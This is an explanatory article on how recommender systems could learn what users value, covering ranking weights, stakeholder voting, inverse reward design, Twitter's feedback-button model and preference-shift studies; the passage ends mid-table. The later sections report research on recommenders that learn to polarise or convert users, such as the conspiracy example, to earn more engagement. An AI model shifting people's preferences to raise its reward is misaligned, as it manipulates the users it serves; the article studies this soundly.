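# Learning what people value from ongoing user feedback in recommender systems

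## The 2021 proposal: let recommenders learn values by interacting with people

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for each user, such as social media posts, videos, products, songs, news stories and jobs. Unlike a search engine, it usually has no query to work from. Most large recommenders rely instead on predictions of how likely the user is to click on an item, like it, reply to it or keep watching.

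Jonathan Stray, Ivan Vendrov, Jeremy Nixon, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed that recommenders should learn what people value through continuing interaction with them. They presented the paper at a workshop in 2020 and posted it online in July 2021. They took the idea from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, even though nobody can write down the right action for every case.

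### How a feed ranks posts

An engagement signal is a recorded user action, such as a click, like, reply or watch time, that a recommender predicts and optimises. For each user u and item i, the system makes a prediction f_k(u,i) for every signal k. For likes, the prediction is simply the probability that u will like i. The operator gives each signal a weight w_k, and the software multiplies and adds:

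score(u,i) = Σ w_k f_k(u,i)

The recommender scores each item and puts the one with the highest score at the top. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) quote a scoring formula of this kind from leaked TikTok documents. It is a weighted sum of the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time.

Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when every prediction stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a feed has two posts, a friend's holiday photo and a quarrel about parking. The operator raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 10 and keeps the weight of a like at 1.

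| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Parking quarrel | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The quarrel ranks above the photo once a reply counts for more than five likes, even though the user and the posts haven't changed.

X, formerly Twitter, also weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like. The company published its working weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. X's developers added a note the next day explaining that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. The probability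 of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports would hardly affect the score without a huge negative weight.

Weights can cause unintended harm. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of the ordinary thumbs-up. Milli and colleagues report that internal evidence later linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Staff usually set such weights by hand, using A/B tests (trials that compare two versions of a product on different groups of users), user surveys and their own judgement.

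Milli and colleagues show that the best weight for a signal, from the user's point of view, depends on both how closely it tracks what the user values and how precisely it can be predicted. They define a signal's value-faithfulness as how much more likely the user is to perform the corresponding action on an item they value more than on one they value less. In their model of one user and two competing producers who do not try to game the ranking, the best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction. A signal that is twice as value-faithful as another but has four times the prediction variance should get half the weight. Value-faithful signals are often scarce, which makes them hard to predict. Netflix, for example, came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, because it had so much more viewing data.

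### Preferences, rewards and values

A revealed preference is what a user seems to want, judging by their behaviour. A stated preference is what a user says they want, through a button, a survey or their own words. Both terms come from economics. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) warns that relying on either has drawbacks. Companies have mostly relied on behaviour. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), they have widely abandoned rating-based systems because ratings predicted behaviour less well. Ratings were bound to do worse on that test. If a user wastes an hour on videos and then rates them badly, the rating may be an excellent guide to whether they want to waste another hour tomorrow, even if it poorly predicts whether they will.

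*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) turns this into a mathematical model in which users' choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. In the model, users can stay for long sessions and get very little out of them, and a platform's changes can raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. Whether more engagement makes users better off depends on the kind of content that produced it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young American adults to design news feeds for imagined people. It found that ranking by stated preference is a promising complement to ranking by engagement. Participants thought engagement metrics persist because they suit the platforms.

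Neither kind of preference is quite the same as a value. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up whose authors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Milli and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean how a user would judge a single item on reflection.

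The proposal also uses several terms from machine learning. A reward function is a rule for scoring outcomes that a learning system is trained to maximise. The weighted sum above is close to a reward function that staff wrote by hand. Reward learning instead infers the function from human behaviour, comparisons, corrections or instructions. One version, inverse reinforcement learning, infers it from observed behaviour, assuming that people roughly pursue what they want. Learning from human feedback asks people to judge or compare outputs, fits a reward function that predicts their judgements, and then trains the system to score well on it. The choice of method matters a good deal for a feed, because inverse reinforcement learning from clicks inherits whatever is wrong with clicks. When people scroll and later regret it, for example, their behaviour doesn't match what they want.

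### From fixing problems to learning values

Stray, Vendrov and their co-authors first collected cases in which operators had changed a real recommender to promote diversity, fairness, well-being, "time well spent" or factual accuracy. They found much the same procedure across these cases and called it values engineering. Staff identify a problem, people label examples of it, a classifier learns from the labels to recognise new examples, and engineers adjust the ranking accordingly.

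Clickbait is one example. If clicks carry weight, a headline that draws clicks and then disappoints will score well, so the formula rewards people for writing such headlines. To prevent this, the company first defines clickbait. Reviewers label a large set of headlines using that definition, and a classifier trained on the labels estimates the probability that a new headline is clickbait. The ranking then moves likely clickbait down, which amounts to adding a term with a negative weight to the sum.

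The 2021 proposal acknowledges that this approach has worked for clickbait and other problems, but criticizes it as reactive, slow and shaped by the designers' views. A problem has to become visible before anyone labels it, and then each problem needs its own definition, labels and classifier. Facebook announced measures against clickbait in August 2014 and was still announcing new ones two years later. Users seldom have a say. A reader who enjoys teasing headlines has no way to register that preference with the classifier, and a reader with a different complaint must wait for a team to take it up.

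So the authors looked for ways to learn complex values directly from the people concerned. They named four directions: better measures of whether a system is aligned, participation by users and others in designing and running it, judgements people reach after informed deliberation, and interactive value learning.

The 2021 proposal starts from the interface. It argues that the recommenders that cause the most trouble have passive, low-bandwidth interfaces. The user scrolls and the system records, so very little information passes between them. A pause over a car crash and a pause over a friend's wedding look alike in the log. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* makes a related point about the ranking formula that Twitter released in 2023. It welcomes the fact that the formula apparently doesn't include predictions of how long a user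 will linger on a post, because people linger over trash they would never recommend. It also welcomes the high weight on "not interested", which lets users improve their feed by spending some time teaching the system what they don't want. It adds that more explicit and intuitive controls would be far better.

In their 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues call for direct user control, which they expect to provide agency and transparency. Someone who can tell the recommender to show fewer quarrels has some power over the feed, and if the system displays its interpretation of what they want, they can also see why the feed looks as it does. Both benefits are plausible, but adding a control doesn't guarantee either. Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, which changed nothing, could still make users more satisfied, and other research in which users failed to notice large effects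 of working controls. They list designing controls that people use as an open problem. The feeds of 2025 and 2026 that users steer in plain language are attempts to solve it.

The paper argues that static training data are inadequate for learning values and that protocols for ongoing interaction should replace surveys. The clickbait classifier, for example, is trained on headlines that reviewers judged under the definition they had at the time, but writers invent new tricks and readers change their minds. Surveys have a similar weakness, because researchers ask fixed questions at a time that suits them. In an ongoing protocol, the system could ask users when its estimate is uncertain, act on their answers, and accept corrections when the result is wrong. The paper points to existing reward-learning methods for doing this, several of them from robotics.

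This argument leaves a gap between what users ask for and what they value. A request for fewer quarrels is a stated preference about a feed, and a recommender could follow thousands of such requests without learning anything about what the user considers important. Sometimes requests and values conflict. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a user asks for dieting videos, if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research indicates that such videos harm people with eating disorders. More bandwidth would help the system interpret the request, but it would still need some other basis for granting or refusing it.

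### Learning from more than one person

A recommender also affects people other than its users. Stray and colleagues use "stakeholders" to mean everyone a design choice affects: users, content creators, the platform, and people who never use it. Their values can conflict, as when one person's free expression may make another feel less safe. A system that learns from stakeholders therefore needs some way to combine what it learns from them.

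The 2021 paper's example of how this could work comes from food delivery. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops to charities. Staff dispatchers chose the charity for each donation by hand, more than a hundred times on a busy day, and 20% of the charities were receiving 70% of the donations. The organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. This required deciding how much further a volunteer should drive so that food reaches a poorer neighbourhood, and the researchers put that question to 23 staff, donors, volunteers and charity employees.

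Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two possible recipients should get the food. The recipients differed in travel time, poverty rate, weeks since the last donation and other factors. The researchers used the answers to fit a set of weights β for each person, so that the estimated worth of a match with features x is the weighted sum βᵀx. The formula that ranks a feed is also a weighted sum, but here each person has their own weights, learned from their considered choices. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who compared their two models, ten preferred the one learned from their answers and five preferred the one they had written.

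For every donation, each participant's model then ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda vote merges the rankings. With m options, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and last place none. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them b, c, a. Option a gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, b gets 1 + 2 = 3, and c gets 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins although only one voter put it first. The rule favours options that nobody ranks very low.

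All but one of the participants thought the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's role. Averaging their suggestions gave staff 46% of the voting power, charities 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The weights were still set by hand, but they applied to people instead of signals, and the participants chose them.

The researchers replayed 1,760 past donations through the finished algorithm. On the Gini index, where 0 means every charity gets the same number of donations and 100 means one charity gets them all, the dispatchers' choices had scored 68 and the algorithm's scored 42. The less-favoured half of the charities went from about 5% of donations to about 20%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are good for a replay, but a replay cannot show whether the charities would have accepted the food or whether volunteers would have driven it. In the design, a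 human dispatcher still makes the final choice.

The most instructive finding in *WeBuildAI* for value learning may be that people's answers depended on how they were asked. One staff member's pairwise choices gave more weight to travel time, because the questions reminded her of daily operations, while the rule she wrote by hand gave more weight to poverty and income. She kept the model learned from her choices because she thought it was truer to practice. A charity worker kept his handwritten rule, although it matched only 76% of his later choices and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should rest on principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. He may have been mistaken about his own values, but it seems at least as likely that accuracy at predicting choices is the wrong measure of whether a model has learned someone's values.

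Three further limits also apply to recommenders. The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers had no contact details for them, and charity staff spoke on their behalf, much as somebody would have to speak for the non-users of a social network. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), which discusses this line of work, objects that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic governance of an algorithm. A Borda vote can rank the options put before it, but it gives nobody a way to ask for different ones. The process would also be hard to scale, because the 23 volunteers spent hours on a decision they cared about, and a platform would need comparable effort from people who opened an app to pass the time.

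### What the paper leaves out

The 2021 paper is a research agenda. It gives no algorithm, so it does not specify what the recommender should ask users, how often, or how their answers should change the ranking. It reports no experiment, and its most concrete precedent, the food-delivery study, involved a few hundred charities and no feed. The paper also does not explain how to handle values that change while the system is learning them. This is a serious omission if a recommender can shift what its users want, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) found with simulated users.

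## The first methods, 2017 to 2021: inferring value from behaviour and sparse feedback

The 2021 proposal pointed to existing methods, including Inverse Reward Design and active reward learning, which researchers had developed for robots and simulated tasks. By then, other researchers had begun to infer rewards from the logs of interactive systems, and a team at Twitter had built a model of value around a single button. All of these methods assume that what a person wants stays fixed while the system learns it.

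### Learning rewards from logs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of what people did, a reward function that would explain their behaviour. Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, tried this on visitors to an archaeological museum, where interactive displays covered eight topics with three objects each. The method needs the recorded sessions, a list of the situations a visitor can be in (here 72 combinations of topic, object and time spent), and the probability that each choice leads to each next situation. It returns weights θ, and the reward for a situation s with features f(s) is θᵀf(s).

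The researchers used a version called maximum entropy, which assumes that the probability of a session ζ grows exponentially with its total reward:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(Σ θᵀf(s)), summed over the situations s in the session

If one session's reward is 1 point higher than another's, the formula makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded sessions most probable, so common behaviours tend to get high rewards.

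Li and colleagues inferred separate weights for adults and children from 4,694 sessions. Food had the highest weight in both groups. The weight for death was 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, which the researchers attributed to children's curiosity about scary things. They did not check the weights against what visitors said they enjoyed. The children's weight for the first object in a display was 0.94, against 0.71 and 0.74 for the other two, which the researchers attributed to most children looking only at the objects in front. If so, part of that weight comes from the object's position, which also gives the top post in a feed an advantage.

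In *Learning Data-Driven Objectives to Optimize Interactive Systems*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2019) went on to use the recovered rewards to change the system itself. Their algorithm works out how a user who wanted those rewards would behave. It then makes the system the decision-maker, which chooses what should follow each user action to maximise the user's reward. Users adapt to the new version, the system collects new logs, and the cycle repeats.

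The fullest tests are in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), and all of them use simulated users. In one set, a quarter of 64 situations carried a reward. When each action could lead to eight situations, the average value to the user rose from 1.98 to 4.04, close to the 4.21 that the algorithm reached when it knew the exact score of every session. The value still reached 3.41 when 60% of the sessions came from users who picked the least sensible action at every step. But with 32 possible next situations, far fewer than the thousands of candidate posts a feed can have, the value rose only from 1.50 to 2.45, even though the algorithm again reached 4.21 with exact scores.

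The method's assumptions about people are a bigger problem for feeds. The 2019 paper treats the user as acting optimally. The 2020 paper allows for errors, but still assumes that users try to get the most out of the system and keep using it because they get something from it. Suppose two people with identical logs each watch an hour of car-crash clips every night. One enjoys them, and the other goes to bed wishing they had stopped watching. Any method that uses only logs must assign the clips the same reward for both people, however much data it has. The redesign step would then make the clips easier to reach. An engineer could add a model of compulsion, but would have to decide in advance which viewing was compulsive.

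Such cases are common, and Stray and colleagues cite research in which many people reported watching more television than they endorsed afterwards. Mistakes cause a similar problem. Someone who clicks a misleading headline wanted the article it promised, but the method assumes they knew what they would get and counts the click in favour of the article they got. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that ranking by engagement on Twitter amplified emotionally charged, hostile content that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents.

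### Treating the ranking formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, infer the true objective from a reward function that an engineer has already written. They treat the written function as evidence about what the engineer wanted, and they interpret it in light of the situations the engineer had in mind. If w̃ stands for the written weights and M̃ for the environment the engineer designed them for, the probability that some other weights w are the true ones is

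P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

Here φ̃ is the average features produced by optimising the written weights in M̃, so wᵀφ̃ measures how good that behaviour is according to w. P(w) is the probability of w before anyone looks at the written weights, and β represents the engineer's assumed competence. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over all the weights the engineer could have written. A candidate w therefore becomes more probable if the written weights lead to better behaviour, according to w, than the alternatives would have.

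In the paper's simulated test, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target, but forgets that lava exists. Because the training map has no lava, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour. The formula therefore leaves the robot uncertain about lava, and a planner that prepares for the worst plausible weights steers around it. A robot that simply maximised the written reward drove into lava more often. The advantage shrank when the robot had to rely on a classifier that had not been trained on lava.

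Stray and colleagues suggested using this method to regularise a recommender's metrics, that is, to keep the system from taking any of them too literally, but did not work out how. An invented example shows one way. Staff test a positive weight on replies while nearly all replies are friendly. Their true objective might give every reply 1 point, or it might give friendly replies 1 point and angry ones −1. If the test feed produces 0.10 friendly replies per post and no angry ones, it scores 0.10 per post under both objectives, so the test cannot show which is right. A later post has a 0.04 chance of getting an angry reply, which adds 0.04 to its score under the first objective and subtracts 0.04 under the second. A cautious recommender would use the lower score or ask the staff what they meant.

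This approach would have been useful when Facebook set the weight of its angry reaction, but it would be hard to carry out because calculating Z̃ requires knowing what feed every alternative set of weights would have produced. According to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, platforms can feasibly test only a small part of that range, and a full ranking formula often has hundreds of additional terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and a feed built this way might rank anything new very low. The most important limitation is that the method recovers the intention of whoever wrote the weights. If staff wanted people to stay longer, even perfect inference would recover that goal rather than what users value.

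### Choosing which question to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to fixing badly specified objectives. Active reward learning is a way of choosing such questions. In the version by Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, a robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. An answer carries at most one bit of information, so the robot looks for the pair that maximises

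H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the outcome is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward function were known, averaged over the reward functions that are still possible.

Applied to a feed, the formula would favour questions whose answers the system cannot predict but the user can easily give. Suppose the system asks the user to choose between a feed with fewer quarrels and one with more. If half of the remaining reward functions imply that the user would certainly choose the first, and half the second, the question is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the two feeds are almost identical, the user would be guessing under every reward function, and the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

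Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on ten people who taught a robot a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores, and the robot varied the speed and angle of its shot. After 15 well-chosen questions, the learned reward predicted 74% of the person's answers to new questions, compared with 62% after 15 random ones. People rated the resulting shot 6.9 out of 9, compared with 5.1 after the random questions.

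A model that also chose its questions well but used a weighted sum of speed and angle scored only 3.4. A weighted sum can represent a preference for harder or softer shots, but not for moderate ones. A feed that ranks posts by a weighted sum has the same problem with someone who wants only a little politics. The flexible model, a Gaussian process, avoids this by estimating a curved reward function together with its uncertainty, but it becomes slow when there are many features, and the robot's task had only two. The golfers had also agreed to answer 50 questions each, which few people would do before using a feed.

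### Twitter's "See less often" button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built the Twitter model without asking users any questions. They used three days of data on the notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent, for example to tell a user that several people had liked a tweet. They applied the method to millions of users, but the published model covers these notifications and not the home feed.

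The model represents value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. Twitter cannot observe V, but it can observe clicks, replies, retweets and other behaviours. The aim is to calculate P(V=1 | behaviours), which could replace the hand-weighted sum in a ranking formula. To connect V to the data, the researchers chose one strong signal, pressing "See less often", as an anchor A. They set P(V=1 | A=1) to 0, assuming that nobody presses the button on a notification they value.

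The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, value affects the chance of pressing. For every pattern b of other behaviours, P(A=1 | b, V=1) differs from P(A=1 | b, V=0).
- Pressing the button does not influence any other behaviour in the model. This is plausible if it is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
- Once a user has pressed, the other direct influences on pressing reveal nothing more about V. In Twitter's case these are seeing the notification in the app's notifications tab, clicking it and opening it from the phone's home screen.

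People who show pattern b and press the button either valued the notification or did not, so

P(A=1, b) = P(A=1 | b, V=0) P(b, V=0) + P(A=1 | b, V=1) P(b, V=1)

A matching equation holds for people who did not press. Twitter can count the left-hand side of each equation. If it also knows the pressing rates, it can solve the two equations for the two unknowns, P(b, V=0) and P(b, V=1), as long as the two pressing rates differ.

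Here is an invented example in which V is the only direct influence on the button. People press it on 10% of the notifications they do not value and on none that they do. Pattern b occurs with 5% of notifications, and 0.2% of notifications have both pattern b and a press. Then

0.002 = 0.10 × P(b, V=0) + 0 × P(b, V=1)

so P(b, V=0) = 0.02. That leaves 0.03 for P(b, V=1), and P(V=1 | b) = 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6.

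People press the button on 4% of notifications with pattern b. That is 40% of the rate for worthless notifications, so the model estimates that 40% of notifications with pattern b are worthless. In this simple version, the less often people complain when they show a behaviour, the more strongly that behaviour indicates value.

The pressing rates depend on guesses. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that users value half of all notifications. In the example, if people press the button on 5% of all notifications and half are worthless, the rate among worthless ones is 10%. If only a quarter are worthless, the rate is 20%, and the answer for b rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers say this guess matters little because the ranking of behaviours stays the same, but it means that 0.6 is not a measured share. To estimate how often people click or open notifications they value, the researchers compared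 notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough heuristic. If the algorithm had been optimised for clicks, its notifications would attract more clicks for reasons unrelated to value.

The researchers fitted three versions of the model. The figures below are the estimated probabilities that a user who took each action valued the notification.

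| Behaviour | V is the only influence on each behaviour | Some behaviours require others | Full model: clicking and opening also affect the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | −99.74 | −0.93 | −0.07 |
| Clicked | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liked | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

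Negative probabilities are impossible, so they show that a model's assumptions do not fit the data. In the worked example, a behaviour with a pressing rate above 10% would get a negative probability. The second version removed most of these, but most behaviours, including clicking, put the probability of value below the researchers' starting assumption of 0.5. People often click on a notification to find out what it is and only then press "See less often", so a click looked like a sign of dislike. Once the researchers let clicking and opening influence whether people press the button, every behaviour except turning notifications off raised the probability above 0.5. This full model ranked retweets above replies and replies above clicks. It also captured combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app raised the probability of value to 0.91 if the user had entered through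 the notification, but left it at 0.64 if the user was already in the app and had clicked there.

The ordering looks sensible, except that lingering for more than 20 seconds ranks above a retweet. The model therefore treats someone who stares at a tweet in disgust and presses nothing as a satisfied reader. The anchor adds information that clicks alone lack, but only about dissatisfaction that people notice and bother to report.

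Milli, Belli and Hardt built their model to measure something other than engagement, so they refused to judge it by engagement. They used a standard handbook on psychological testing, which lists five kinds of evidence that a measure is valid. They tested one of them, whether the relationships inside the model match expectations. This is fairly weak support, because they had added the links from clicking and opening after an earlier version gave implausible results. A plausible ordering in the revised model is therefore not much independent evidence that the ordering is right.

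For the other four kinds, the paper describes what a platform should check. The platform could compare the estimates with survey answers, study why people press each button, and see whether users complain or leave once the measure is used to choose recommendations. It should also check whether the behaviours it records are rich enough to capture value at all. The paper warns that a platform that records only clicks can't measure value well from them. It also says a like would be a poor anchor because people use likes to bookmark tweets and to end conversations.

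### How often people press, and what happens then

Few people use such buttons. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than "follow". Their report draws on a workshop with 18 participants, and most of the evidence comes from large platforms. One platform increased participation up to tenfold by making its controls easier to find and use. On Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. However, the fact that someone doesn't use a control is weak evidence of what they want. When Meta let users choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden.

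Rare complaints can still improve a feed if the platform pools them. Facebook used signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict what people would dislike, and added the prediction to its ranking. Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. This supports the idea behind the Twitter anchor, which also learns from a small number of button presses among millions of users. But the people who complain are not a random sample, and some report posts to hurt an opponent, so a model fitted to their presses applies their habits to everyone else.

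Surveys about individual posts avoid some of this, because the platform decides whom to ask. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them. But platforms can survey only a small fraction of users and must predict everyone else's answers. One platform said the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2.

Feedback buttons may also have little effect. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* used data that 22,722 volunteers shared about their use of YouTube's controls. Engadget reported that "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. People who learn that a button barely works have good reason to stop pressing it, which would leave even less feedback for training a model like Twitter's.

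YouTube replied, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. That is a fair reason for restraint, but the button doesn't let users say whether they object to the video, the subject or the repetition, so YouTube has to guess. Some participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues thought that requests in ordinary language could solve this. Others wondered how to get users to write such requests when they rarely press a button.

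## 2022 to 2024: recommenders can change the preferences they learn from

The Twitter model and the other methods from 2017 to 2021 treat what a user values as fixed. But a recommender that learns what a user wants also chooses what they see next, which can change what they want. Any change in what a user wants is a preference shift, whether or not the recommender caused it.

A recommender shows a few political posts to a user with a mild interest in politics, they click on some, and it shows them more. A few months later, they click on nearly all of them. The system may have discovered an interest that was there from the start, or it may have created one, and the log fits both explanations. Behaviour both reflects and shapes preferences, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues warn in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a recommender can turn this into a runaway loop.

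A myopic recommender, which picks whatever will do best right now, can start the loop by accident. A recommender has an incentive to start it when engineers reward the system for total engagement over a long period. They usually do this through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people with those tastes click more predictably. A policy that gradually moves users towards these tastes will collect more engagement, even if nobody asked for users' tastes to be changed.

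*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) pointed out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by changing its users instead of its predictions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulated a recommender that learned to polarise users early on so that later posts matching their new views would succeed more often.

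### Predicting and penalising shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell looked for a way to detect such shifts before a recommender is deployed. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and an item as a list x of the same length. The user's engagement with the item is the weighted sum u_tᵀx. At each step, the recommender shows a slate, or short list of items, and the user picks one.

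The researchers can't observe a user's current preferences, u_t, so they train a neural network to estimate them from the user's past slates and choices. The network outputs probabilities over possible preferences, which a fixed formula, the choice model, converts into probabilities for the next choice. The formula assumes that an item's chance of being chosen grows exponentially with the engagement it offers. Training compares these predictions with the user's actual choices. The training data doesn't include preferences, so the network has to learn preferences, and ways for them to change, that explain the choices.

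The researchers test a new recommender on a simulated user. The recommender picks a slate, and the researchers draw the user's choice from the model, add the slate and choice to the history, and repeat. The network's later estimates show how that recommender would change the user's preferences.

The researchers don't try to say which shifts are good. They name two that they are willing to trust, called safe shifts, and penalise departures from them. The first is no change at all from the initial preferences u₀. The second is whatever change the user would undergo with a recommender that chose items at random, which they call natural. The distance between the user's actual path and a safe one is

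D = Σ E[x_tᵀu_t − x_tᵀu_t^safe]

where x_t is the item the user chose at time t, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the sum runs over all the steps.

Suppose a recommender shifts a user's preferences from (1,0) to (0,1), and the user then picks the item (0,1). Engagement is 0×0 + 1×1 = 1 under the new preferences and 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 under the initial ones, so this step adds 1 to the distance from the initial preferences. If the user had picked (0.7, 0.7), engagement would be 0.7 under both and the step would add nothing. The measure therefore penalises recommending items that users would not have wanted under their initial preferences, but it can miss a complete change of taste if the recommended items suit the old and new tastes equally.

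The researchers subtract a third of each distance from engagement, so the penalised recommender in effect maximises the sum of three equally weighted scores: engagement under the user's actual preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had with a random feed.

They tested this on simulated users who drift towards preferences that the feed seems likely to satisfy. The table gives average totals, all measured with the users' true preferences.

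| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long-horizon, penalised, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

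Without a penalty, long-horizon training got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things that would not have interested them before. The penalty reversed this. The penalised system was trained to maximise the sum on which it scored 16.05, so that score is not independent evidence that users were better off. The 15.52 is more impressive, because that recommender was trained only on the learned model and then did nearly as well with the users themselves.

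The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight. It was 8% compared with the myopic recommender but 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon one, which a company already using long-horizon training would notice. The learned model also overrated the worst recommender, estimating the sum for an unpenalised system trained on it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked that system below the penalised one, but anyone using the model as a safety check would have underestimated the damage.

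The simulation also made the problem easy to find. The researchers built in two attractor points, regions where users choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences toward them. Real preferences may have no such points, or hundreds. The method also needs a model of how users choose. It worked fairly well when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong one, but any such model assumes that choices express preferences, so it would treat an hour spent watching car-crash clips as evidence that the viewer likes them, even if the viewer regrets it.

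Random recommendation is a doubtful stand-in for natural preference change because what a random feed shows depends on what people upload. If half the posts on a platform are quarrels, the "natural" change is the change in someone who reads many quarrels. Without a recommender, a person would search, ask friends or do something else instead of reading a random feed. The researchers' ideal was the change that users would choose if they could see and consider everything available, but they used random slates because nobody can collect data on such users.

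### When the person keeping score changes

Two years later, three of the four researchers returned to the underlying problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). The paper extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds a set of cognitive states θ, which include anything that affects how a person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

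Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each exposure at +100. If the system exposes him three times, the original Bob scores the whole history at −300 and the converted Bob scores it at +300. If Bob scores each exposure by his preferences at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him is the best policy by that measure. No policy is best for both Bobs, and the mathematics does not determine which of them is right. If Bob had instead received an education that he at first resented, we might side with the later Bob, even with the same numbers.

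Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could choose.

| Objective | Whose score counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards influence that raises later scores |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards any influence that wins the final person's approval |
| Initial | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can still reward influence |
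| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still reward influence |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Still rewards some influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One version that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the version, and it can still reward influence away from it |
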